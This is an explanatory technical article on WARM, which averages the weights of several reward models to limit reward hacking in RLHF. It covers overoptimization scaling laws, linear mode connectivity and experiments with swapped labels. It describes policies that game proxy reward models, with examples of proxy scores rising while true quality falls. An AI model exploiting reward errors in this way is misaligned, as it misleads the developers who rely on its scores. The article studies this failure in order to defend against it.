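# Weight-averaged reward models and policies as a defense against reward hacking

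## What is reward hacking, and what does it mean to average weights?

Reward hacking, also called overoptimization, is a failure in training language models. Developers train a language model to earn high scores from a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would like. Those predictions contain errors. With enough training, the language model finds outputs that exploit the errors, and its score keeps rising while the quality the score should measure falls.

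Two methods from Google DeepMind try to limit reward hacking by averaging the weights of neural networks, which are the numbers a network learns in training. *WARM* (Weight Averaged Reward Models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages several reward models into one. WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies) averages the language models being trained. Both methods depend on a finding that surprised many people in the field. Under the right conditions, averaging the corresponding weights of two large networks produces a network that works at least as well as either original.

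### How a language model learns from preferences

Language models are trained in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of web text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers, and the result is called the SFT model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples. Each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Researchers call the language model a policy at this stage.

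Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL, where the reward model's scores replaced human labels. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

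A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. People find it hard to give such numbers consistently, so labelers choose between two answers instead. The Bradley-Terry model links the choices to the numbers. It assumes that

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training then minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all labeled pairs, where y⁺ is the answer the labeler chose. If the model scores one answer 2 points above another, the implied probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer is 88%. The loss is 0.13 if the labeler did prefer it and 2.13, about seventeen times as much, if the labeler chose the other answer. Labels that contradict what the model has learned so far, including mistaken labels, therefore have the most influence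 on training. The loss also depends only on differences between rewards, so a reward has no natural zero, and scores from two reward models need rescaling before they can be compared.

In RL the policy's score comes from this learned proxy reward model. Most developers also penalize the policy for moving away from the SFT model, and maximize

E[r(x, y)] − c · KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

Here π is the policy and c sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically. At a KL of 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), the policy's answers are about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, in the geometric mean.

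This objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by exp(r(x, y)/c). Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, because normalizing it means summing over every possible answer, and RL only approximates it. If the reward model overrates an answer by 3c, the optimal policy produces that answer about twenty times too often, relative to answers that the reward model scores correctly.

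Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the weights alone. The SFT model writes N answers and the user keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL has a closed form. Rank all possible answers by reward and let u run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer has a uniform u. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 answers must all fall below it, and the KL between those two densities is

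log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives about 1.2 nats for N = 8 and about 5.9 for N = 1000. The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, because a real language model can write the same answer twice, which makes the true KL lower. The KL grows slowly with N, and going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about four nats.

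### What happens when optimization goes too far

Measuring reward hacking requires a judgment of quality separate from the reward being optimized, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold reward.

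One prompt from the study was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", at a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris. The proxy reward had gone up to 0.90 and the gold reward down to −0.34. Single prompts are noisy (at N = 30,000 the winner was a description of a pothole that the gold model quite liked), but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Writing d for the square root of the KL, and R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

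- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with a separate α and β for each method. The best-of-N curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance, which is four times the KL, the whole gain is gone. The RL curve bends down more gently and loses its gain only at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The authors chose the best-of-N form after seeing data up to N = 1,000 and then ran the experiment to N = 60,000, where it held up. That makes it a real prediction, which is more than one can say for many fitted curves. The RL form has a known flaw near zero, where its slope is infinite.

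RL also used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. The paper concluded that KL cannot be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods such as these, only within one method. It is still useful for comparing two reward models under the same RL algorithm.

To explain why the gold reward falls instead of leveling off, Gao and colleagues start with a simple case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, so the gold reward rises by only a fraction Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the proxy's rise. Because that fraction is always positive, this kind of noise can slow the gold reward's rise but can't make it fall. They mainly suspect that the decline comes from answers outside the range of the training data.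 For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training set, the proxy may reward length without limit, well past the point where it helps. They interpret the α term as the loss from noise and the β term as mostly the loss from out-of-range answers, but they didn't measure the two separately.

Larger proxy reward models did better. In RL, α stayed nearly constant as reward-model size increased, while β fell smoothly. The paper interprets this to mean that a larger reward model mainly resists out-of-range answers better. More data also helped, but reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same data four times made no difference to the gold reward, while four times as much fresh data improved it substantially. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than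 a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward that the policy reached at a given KL but left the gold reward at that KL unchanged. The policy followed the same curve of gold reward against KL and stopped sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warned that this might depend heavily on their hyperparameters (the settings of the training run, such as the learning rate), and the result comes from one setup in 2022. If it holds generally, a KL penalty can keep a policy out of the high-KL region where gold reward falls, but it can't improve the gold reward there. Reaching a higher peak requires a better reward model.

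As the study acknowledges, its experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth by definition, so it captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but misses any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

### What later work has added

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that Gao's RL curve fits these methods too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. A plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the hump.

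For best-of-N, Khalaf and colleagues proved that the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or, less intuitively, fall and then rise. In an artificial test, they made the proxy reward differ from the true reward only among the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Softening the choice, so that the top-scoring answer is not always picked, then beat plain best-of-N by about 10% in true reward from roughly 50 samples on. Errors confined to the top of the ranking do this much damage because optimization selects the answers ranked there.

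Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove in a simplified model that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Ten times as much preference data therefore justifies only about 2.3 extra nats of KL. They tested the law's dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward with clean labels, and about 95 to 96% with a third of the labels flipped. Plain log M fitted marginally better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels, so the square root form remains open to dispute. The tests covered best-of-N and an idealized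 reweighting of sampled answers, leaving policy training and human preferences to future work.

Earlier studies found that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how it behaves under optimization, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers trained judges that write out their verdict on two stories, then used those verdicts to train policies. In one comparison, a judge with 79.2% accuracy on the test set trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Across eight matched setups, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the test set, but judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven. These policies were rated by a larger learned judge. When a different model compared the stories, it preferred those from the answer-at-once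 policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The ranking of the policies is therefore uncertain, and the earlier studies are stronger evidence against relying on test-set accuracy.

### The two errors that WARM targets

Ramé and colleagues trace reward hacking to two weaknesses in the reward model. The first is distribution shift. The reward model learns from labelers' comparisons of a fixed set of answers, often from other models. The policy's answers differ from these at the start of RL and drift further with every step. On such out-of-distribution (OOD) data, the reward model may rely on features that only happened to correlate with quality in training. It may also give more extreme scores, which pull the policy further from the training data, where the scores are even less reliable.

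The second weakness is inconsistent labels. Ramé and colleagues cite a 72.6% agreement rate between labelers for InstructGPT. If every pair had one right answer and labelers made mistakes independently, that rate would mean each labeler gets about 16% of pairs wrong. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports 72% agreement between labelers in its training data, and the researchers themselves agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

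Averaging over enough labelers cancels out their independent errors but not the habits they share. Tired or hurried labelers may fall back on length, bullet points or politeness when judging responses. If they all do, their labels agree and the reward model learns to treat those features as quality. Ziegler and colleagues warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that their models had an incentive to exploit such quirks of the labeling process, and that asking the same labelers to evaluate the result would not expose the problem.

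A developer can correct distribution shift directly by collecting fresh labels on the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold reward. The extra rounds don't reduce the losses in α, and people have to label new answers for each one. Averaging is meant to get more out of the labels a developer already has.

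### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

Suppose a developer has trained M reward models on the same preference data, with weights φ₁ to φ_M. The developer can combine the models in two ways.

- A prediction ensemble (ENS) runs all M networks on an answer and averages their scores: [r(x, y; φ₁) + … + r(x, y; φ_M)] / M.
- A weight average (WA) first averages the parameters, φ_WA = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M, and then runs that one network: r(x, y; φ_WA).

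Ensembles of reward models are an established way to reduce reward hacking, but the memory and compute they need grow in proportion to the number of models. Running a weight-averaged model takes the same memory and compute as running a single model, however many models are averaged.

For a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the outputs. Neural networks are not linear, and in general there is no reason to expect a weight average to work. Take a toy network with two weights that computes a·b·x. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute x, so an ensemble of the two also computes x. The weight average is (0, 0), which returns zero for every input. Large networks have the same problem because one can reorder the hidden units of a layer without changing what the network computes. Two networks may therefore have learned the same thing but stored it in different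 units.

Averaging works when the networks have linear mode connectivity. This property concerns the networks on the straight line between two sets of weights, (1 − t)·φ₁ + t·φ₂ with t from 0 to 1. Frankle and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, call two networks linearly mode connected if error does not rise appreciably along this line. In practice, they tolerated a rise of less than 2 percentage points. Ramé and colleagues require the accuracy at each point to be at least the average of the two endpoint accuracies, weighted by the same t. If one reward model scores 76% and the other 74%, their midpoint must score at least 75%. Averaging is attractive because the midpoint can score higher than both models.

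To find out when the property appears, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of one network with different random noise, such as a different order of the training data, and checked the line between their final weights. *Model Merging* (2026) recounts that standard image models became stable to this noise early in training. Copies that split after that point still ended up in the same linearly connected region, while copies that split too early did not.

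This is why shared pre-training matters. Two reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network share most of their training, and fine-tuning moves each of them only a little. Their hidden units stay aligned, and their weights stay close enough to average without losing much accuracy. Ramé and colleagues note that networks trained from scratch lack this property, even when they start from the same random weights. A reward model from a different pre-training run can therefore be used in an ensemble but not in a weight average.

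The idea developed in computer vision. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues and, separately, Garipov and colleagues found that curved paths of low error connect independently trained networks. Stochastic weight averaging applied a related idea by averaging checkpoints, the saved states of a network, from a single training run. Model soups averaged the final weights of several fine-tuning runs that shared a starting point but differed in settings such as the learning rate. Developers usually train many such variants anyway to find the best settings, and they used to discard all but one. Later methods dropped the identical starting point and required only shared pre-training. Much of this work aimed for classifiers that stay accurate on unfamiliar images, and reward models face a similar problem when they score a policy's unfamiliar answers. Ramé and colleagues present WARM as the first use of weight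 averaging for reward models.

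## How is a weight-averaged reward model built?

WARM changes how a developer makes the reward model and leaves the rest of the training pipeline alone. In practice, the recipe of Ramé and colleagues comes to five steps:

1. Take an SFT model and replace its final layer with a new one that outputs a single number.
2. Train only the new layer on the preference data, keeping the rest of the network frozen. This is called linear probing.
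3. Starting from that layer, fine-tune the whole network M times on the same preference data, with small differences between the runs.
4. Average the final weights of the M runs, giving each run equal weight.
5. Use the averaged network as the proxy reward model in RL.

The researchers tried this on a standard summarization task, in which a model condenses Reddit posts. The dataset has 123,000 posts, and they held out about 5% for validation. Variants of GPT-3 had written the candidate summaries. A large Google model, PaLM-L, prompted to imitate human preferences, picked the better summary in each pair. The reward models were much smaller, with about 1 billion parameters according to slides by Ramé and colleagues. Each trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 128.

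### A common starting point

The first two steps keep the M networks linearly connected, so that averaging their weights produces a working reward model. Shared pre-training is the main reason they stay connected, because the runs start with their hidden units already aligned.

Two recent results complicate the rule that networks must share pre-training. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that very wide networks can be linearly connected even after independent training, provided one rescales the merged network's outputs. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) describes language models that are not linearly connected even though they share a base model. When the researchers interpolated between two models trained with different loss functions, the loss on correct answers rose sharply past the midpoint. Their measure penalizes longer answers, which one of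 the methods produces, but they judged that length alone could not explain the rise. WARM's runs all use the same loss, which makes such a barrier less likely, but a developer should still check that the average works before relying on it.

Pre-training can't supply the final layer, because a language model has no layer that outputs a reward. The simplest option is to fill the new layer with random numbers and start fine-tuning. To see why this causes trouble, write the reward as r(x, y) = ω · f(x, y), where f is the list of features that the network computes for an answer and ω is the new layer. For one labeled pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the preferred answer's features is

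−σ(−m) · ω, where m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Training therefore pushes the features along ω. If ω is random, the network starts by shifting good pre-trained features in an arbitrary direction, which differs between runs with different random layers. The push is also strong at first, because a random layer can't separate good answers from bad ones. At a margin m of zero, the factor σ(−m) is 0.5. A probed layer already points in a useful direction, and on pairs that it ranks correctly by a margin of 2, the factor is only 0.12. The features then move less, so the runs stay closer to their common starting point and to each other.

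Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing alone on ten datasets. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on familiar data (85% versus 83%) but lower accuracy on OOD data (59% versus 66%). They attribute this to fine-tuning changing the features of images like those in the training set more than it changes other features. The final layer adapts to the changed features and then works less well with the others. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning moved the features 10 to 100 times less than fine-tuning from a randomly initialized final layer. It also had the best accuracy on both kinds of data, beating ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 points on OOD data.

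That study concerned single networks. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) tested averaged ones in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, an earlier image-classification paper with the same first author as WARM. On a benchmark of five image datasets, they trained 20 networks per test and combined them both as a prediction ensemble and as a weight average. With a random final layer, the ensemble reached 67.1% accuracy and the weight average 66.8%. With a probed layer, the figures were 67.2% and 67.6%. Probing also improved single networks, from 64.6% to 65.6%, which means much of its benefit is unrelated to averaging. The slides on WARM describe the same pattern: weight averaging matched or beat ensembling except without linear probing.

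### How different should the runs be?

Averaging M identical networks returns the same network, so the runs have to differ. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues derived a formula that shows how much the differences matter. For squared error, and for runs drawn from the same training procedure, the expected error of a weight average on new data is

bias² + (1/M) · var + ((M − 1)/M) · cov + O(Δ²),

averaged over the test inputs. The bias is the error that the average prediction of all possible runs would still make, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The variance (var) measures how much one run's prediction scatters around that average, and the covariance (cov) measures how far two runs scatter together. Δ is the largest distance between any run's weights and the averaged weights. The last term appears because a weight average only approximates an ensemble, and the approximation gets worse as the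 weights move apart.

If the predictions of any two runs have a correlation of 0.9, averaging six runs removes only about 8% of the variance, and adding more runs can never remove more than 10%. At a correlation of 0.5, six runs remove about 42%. Making the runs more different lowers the correlation but also increases Δ, and beyond some point the networks stop being linearly connected. In the image experiments, averages of runs with extreme settings, or with different initial final layers, were sometimes worse than the individual networks. The formula can't be used to find that point. Reward models also train with a different loss, so the formula is a guide to the trade-off and can't predict WARM's accuracy.

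Ramé and colleagues therefore varied the runs only mildly. The table lists the settings for their reward models and the pair of models they used to test each kind of difference.

| What differs | Setting in WARM | Pair in the interpolation test |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the preference data | Reshuffled for each run | Same settings, different order |
| Learning rate | 1e-5, 4e-5 or 1e-4 | 4e-5 and 1e-4 |
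| Dropout probability | 0.05 or 0.1 | None |
| SFT checkpoint at the start (Baklava) | 8k, 10k or 12k steps | 8k and 12k steps |
| Training step within one run | Final step only | 8k and 10k steps |

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from depending on any single unit. The learning rates span a factor of ten, which is a fairly wide range to call "mild".

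Baklava, a new method, starts different reward models from different checkpoints of the same SFT run, so they begin with different degrees of specialization in summarizing. Normally, every reward model starts from the last checkpoint. Developers already save the earlier checkpoints during SFT, so Baklava adds no training. The name refers to the diamond shape formed as the paths spread out from the pre-trained model and come together again in the average. (Earlier averaging methods were called soups and ratatouille.) All the runs still use the same probed final layer, even though the networks underneath it differ.

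The earliest checkpoint comes two-thirds of the way through the SFT run because starting too early would drastically reduce the reward model's accuracy. This choice seems to have been safe, since the most accurate of the ten reward models in the main experiment started from the 12k checkpoint and the third most accurate started from the 8k one.

All of these runs use the same set of labels. As an extension, Ramé and colleagues suggest training the models on data from different groups of labelers, which would make them differ more substantially than shuffling does.

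### What lies between two reward models

To check that reward models can be averaged, Ramé and colleagues interpolated between the weights of two of them and measured the accuracy of the resulting networks on OOD data. The data consisted of 92,000 pairs of summaries written by several PaLM-XS policies, which are one size larger than the reward models. Some of these policies had only been pre-trained, while others had also gone through SFT or RL. The researchers sampled from them at high temperature to make the summaries more varied. A reward model counts as correct on a pair if it scores the preferred summary at least as high as the other.

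At each point, they compared the accuracy of the interpolated network with that of an ensemble that mixed the two models' scores in the same proportion, and with a straight line drawn between the two models' own accuracies. Linear mode connectivity requires the interpolated network to be at least as accurate as the straight line. The interpolated networks met this condition and were more accurate than the line, while the ensemble was slightly less accurate than the interpolated networks.

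The gains were small, with all accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%. That spread of 0.7 percentage points is roughly 640 of the 92,000 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.14 points, so a gain of several tenths of a point is probably real. However, the published curves show only one pair of models for each kind of difference. These model pairs are enough to show that averaging works in these cases, but too few to rank learning rate, data order and Baklava as sources of difference.

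The two checkpoints from a single run benefited less from averaging than the pairs from separate runs. This was disappointing because averaging along one run would have avoided the need to train M models. Ramé and colleagues list this as a negative result in the conference version of the paper and explain it by the same trade-off, since late checkpoints from one run are too similar for averaging to help much, and early ones are different but less accurate. WARM therefore uses only the last checkpoint of each run.

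Earlier work on images also found that averaging across separate runs worked better than averaging along one run, and the differences were larger. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs, clip art and product images and tested them on artworks. A single network reached 62.9% accuracy, an average along one run 65.0%, and an average across separate runs 67.3%. Averaging along a run clearly helped there, so the weak result for reward models may depend on the choice of checkpoints. The WARM experiment interpolated between only two checkpoints, both from the last fifth of training.

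### Choosing which models to average

A uniform average gives a bad run as much influence as a good one. On one of the image datasets, averaging all 20 networks with a randomly initialized final layer gave 48.9% accuracy, while averaging a selected subset gave 50.5%. To limit the influence of bad runs in WARM, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models on the clean labels, ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 OOD pairs, and averaged the best M. "WARM with M = 2" averages the two most accurate models, and M = 6 leaves out the bottom four.

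They compared this ordering with random orderings and with one that started from the worst model, and found that adding models from best to worst worked reliably. The orderings can differ only for M below 10, since at M = 10 they all average the same models. They speculate that the greedy rule from the image work, which adds a network only if it raises the average's validation accuracy, would do better, but they did not try it. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which tested WARM as a baseline for another method, also averaged six reward models, citing the original recommendations.

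The ranking uses the same OOD pairs that the paper reports accuracy on. Some models rank high partly by luck on those pairs, so their reported accuracy is slightly too high. If all ten models were equally good and their errors independent, the top one would appear about 0.2 points better than it is. The effect would be smaller if the models made mistakes on the same pairs. A 0.2-point difference is small, but it is over a quarter of the whole spread in the interpolation experiment. The image study avoided the problem by ranking its networks on held-out data from the training domains and testing them on a domain not used in training.

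Some of the OOD summaries used to select models for WARM came from policies that had already been through RL, so they resemble what a reward model has to score later. Selecting models on labeled examples like these is a modest correction for distribution shift, separate from averaging. A developer who can rank models only on ordinary validation data might choose worse ones to average. This selection doesn't favor WARM over the single reward models in the paper's comparisons, because those were the two best models from the same ranking.

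### Training the policy

RL then runs as it would with any single reward model. Ramé and colleagues used a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an answer more likely when its reward is above a baseline and less likely when it is below. A value model learned to predict that baseline, which makes the updates less noisy. The policy and the value model were both PaLM-XS models that started from the same SFT model. Ramé and colleagues kept the reward model's weights fixed and used the usual KL penalty towards the SFT model, with a strength c of 0.003 in the main experiment.

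## Why might a weight average be more robust than an average of predictions?

A weight average and a prediction ensemble of the same reward models give nearly the same scores when the models' weights lie close together. To see why, write δᵢ = φᵢ − φ_WA for the difference between run i's weights and the average weights, and expand that run's reward around φ_WA:

r(x, y; φᵢ) = r(x, y; φ_WA) + g · δᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ + …

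Here g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, both taken at φ_WA. The ensemble's score is the mean of these rewards over the M runs. The differences δᵢ add up to zero, because φ_WA is the mean of the weights, so the terms in g cancel. This leaves

ENS − WA ≈ (1/2M) · Σ δᵢᵀHδᵢ.

Halving the distance between the runs therefore cuts the gap between the two averages to a quarter. For two runs, the gap is ⅛ dᵀHd, where d = φ₁ − φ₂. In the earlier toy network a·b·x, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are far apart, and the formula gives a gap of x, which is the ensemble's entire output.

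Ramé and colleagues use this expansion to justify treating a weight average as an approximation of an ensemble that takes less compute. Both reduce variance, because the runs' independent errors partly cancel. In earlier work on image classifiers, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues derived an error formula for weight averages that matches the standard formula for ensembles except for an O(Δ²) term, which the expansion explains. If variance is the main source of error on OOD data, as that earlier work argued, both kinds of average should beat a single reward model there.

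The near-tie also appears outside language models. *Discovering Physical Directions in Weight Space* (2026) combined two networks trained to simulate physical systems. On one benchmark, the weight average had an overall error of 0.165, and the average of the outputs had an error of 0.164. However, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that averaging the weights of independently trained graph neural networks generally gave worse results than using a single network.

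*On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) describes weight averaging as one optimization step on a quadratic loss whose minimum is at a randomly drawn trained model. Averaging should work well if the models all lie in one bowl-shaped region of the real loss, and badly if they lie in separate regions. The argument is only about weights, so it can't establish whether a weight average should beat an ensemble.

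Wortsman and colleagues addressed that comparison for classifiers in *Model soups* (2022). The equivalent approximation for two reward models and one labeled pair is

loss(WA) − loss(ENS) ≈ ⅛ · [σ(m)σ(−m) · (m₁ − m₂)² − L″].

Here m₁ and m₂ are the margins by which the two models prefer the labeler's choice, m is the weight average's margin, and L″ is the curvature of the loss along the line between the models. Disagreement between the models favors the ensemble, and a loss that curves upward favors the weight average. In the image experiments, the approximation strongly correlated with the measured difference once the researchers excluded runs with the highest learning rate. However, using the formula requires knowing the curvature, and the formula doesn't explain why weight averaging should compare more favorably on unfamiliar data.

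### Training on swapped labels

Ramé and colleagues noticed that weight averages were slightly more accurate than ensembles on OOD data, both in their own tests and in earlier work on images. To investigate, they swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs, so that the worse summary counted as the preferred one. They trained two reward models on this data with the same settings but with the data in a different order. They then combined the two models in varying proportions, by weight averaging and by ensembling, and compared the results on four sets of pairs.

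| Pairs | Approximate range of all accuracies | WA compared with ENS |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% | Lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89.4–90.2% | Slightly lower |
| Validation pairs | 76.6–77.8% | Similar or higher |
| OOD pairs | 70.8–71.6% | Higher |

The ranges come from the axes of the published plots and cover the individual models as well as both kinds of average. On the swapped pairs, a model counts as accurate if it agrees with the wrong label, so lower accuracy is better.

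A reward model that had memorized none of the swapped labels would still agree with about 23% of them by mistake, if it ranked those pairs as well as it ranks validation pairs. Both models actually agreed with 45–49%, so they had memorized a good share of the swapped labels. Weight averaging removed some of this memorization, but at most about a sixth of the roughly 24 points it added, because the whole plotted range is only 4 points wide.

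The OOD gain is even smaller, with all the accuracies within about 0.8 points of each other, or roughly 740 of the 92,000 pairs. With clean labels, accuracies in the same setup were about 75.8–76.5%. Swapping a quarter of the labels therefore lowered accuracy by around 5 points, and using a weight average instead of an ensemble recovered less than one of them. Ramé and colleagues call the weight average "far better" than the ensemble on OOD data, which overstates the difference.

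The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. Ramé and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of reward models and report the same pattern in all of them. The difference between the weight average and the ensemble ranged from about −6 points, on swapped labels, to about +2. The advantage of weight averaging grew as the test data differed more from the training data.

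No general rule predicts which labels were randomly swapped, so a network can fit a swapped label only by memorizing details of that particular pair. Human mistakes often follow a rule, such as preferring longer answers, and a network can learn that rule without memorizing individual pairs. The experiment therefore tests weight averaging on the kind of error it can best remove.

Another, simpler explanation is that the weight average may just be a less closely fitted model, since it fitted the correct training labels slightly less well too. Stopping training early can have the same effect. Ramé and colleagues compared the average only with the ensemble and the individual models, so this possibility remains open.

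Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against the simpler explanation in *BUMP*, although they studied image classifiers. They trained 100 networks from different random weights, grouped them into 50 pairs, and reordered the hidden units of one network in each pair to match the other. Moving a network's weights 10% of the way towards its partner's raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points in the widest networks with tabulated results. Moving them the same distance in a random direction made no difference. Moving them towards an altered partner, with about half of the weight differences reversed, lowered accuracy by 0.08 points. The gain therefore depended on what the other network had learned.

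Kiss and colleagues also found that combining mixed weights with averaged predictions beat averaging predictions alone, which suggests that mixing weights has an effect that averaging predictions does not. Unlike WARM's networks, however, theirs were most accurate near the two ends of the line and less accurate towards the middle, which is the part WARM uses.

### How rarely learned features lose weight

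Ramé and colleagues explain the swapped-label result with a simplified network adapted from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023). The network has two layers and sorts inputs into two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input contains several features, and feature j appears as a vector close to y·zⱼ. The first layer, f, either lets a feature through (fⱼ = 1) or blocks it (fⱼ = 0). The second layer, ω, turns the features into a score. With unlimited training data, the best ω is the sum of zⱼ over the features that f lets through.

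A training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. If it does, the feature is present in both layers. If it doesn't, the feature is missing from both. In a single run, then, the feature contributes

fⱼ · fⱼ · |zⱼ|² = fⱼ · |zⱼ|²

to the score for the correct class, since the square of 0 or 1 is the same number. An ensemble averages this contribution over the runs. With many runs, the feature's weight approaches pⱼ.

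A weight average takes the mean of each layer first and multiplies afterwards. The first layer then passes feature j at strength pⱼ, and the second layer reads it at strength pⱼ. Its weight in the score is the product:

- ENS: r(x) → y · Σ pⱼ · |zⱼ|²
- WA: r(x) → y · Σ pⱼ² · |zⱼ|²

If 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another, equally large one, the ensemble weights them 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. The weight average gives them 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1. If the rare feature is a detail that helped one run memorize a swapped label, the weight average mostly filters it out. Ramé and colleagues compare this to a logical AND, because a feature has to be present in both averaged layers to count.

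The paper gives only the limit of infinitely many runs. The case of finite M is not in it, but it follows from the same assumptions. If k of the M runs learn a feature, its weight is k/M in the ensemble and (k/M)² in the weight average. The number k has mean Mp and variance Mp(1 − p), so the expected weight under WA is

p² + p(1 − p)/M.

| Runs averaged | WA weight at p = 0.9 | WA weight at p = 0.1 | Ratio |
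|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.055 | 15.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.025 | 33 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.019 | 43 to 1 |
| Infinitely many | 0.810 | 0.010 | 81 to 1 |

The ensemble's ratio is 9 to 1 in every row. With six runs, the weight average's ratio is less than half the limiting ratio, and the swapped-label experiment used only two runs.

The ensemble's weight on a feature exceeds the weight average's by (k/M)(1 − k/M), which is the second-order gap in the expansion at the start of the section. The two methods therefore differ only on features that some runs learned and others missed.

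For example, suppose two runs have both learned a general feature that adds 1 point in favor of the truly better summary. One run has also memorized the swapped label through a detail that adds 3 points in favor of the worse summary, so it scores the pair 1 − 3 = −2. The ensemble halves the detail's influence and scores the pair 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which still agrees with the bad label. The weight average cuts the detail's influence to a quarter and scores the pair 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, which correctly favors the better summary.

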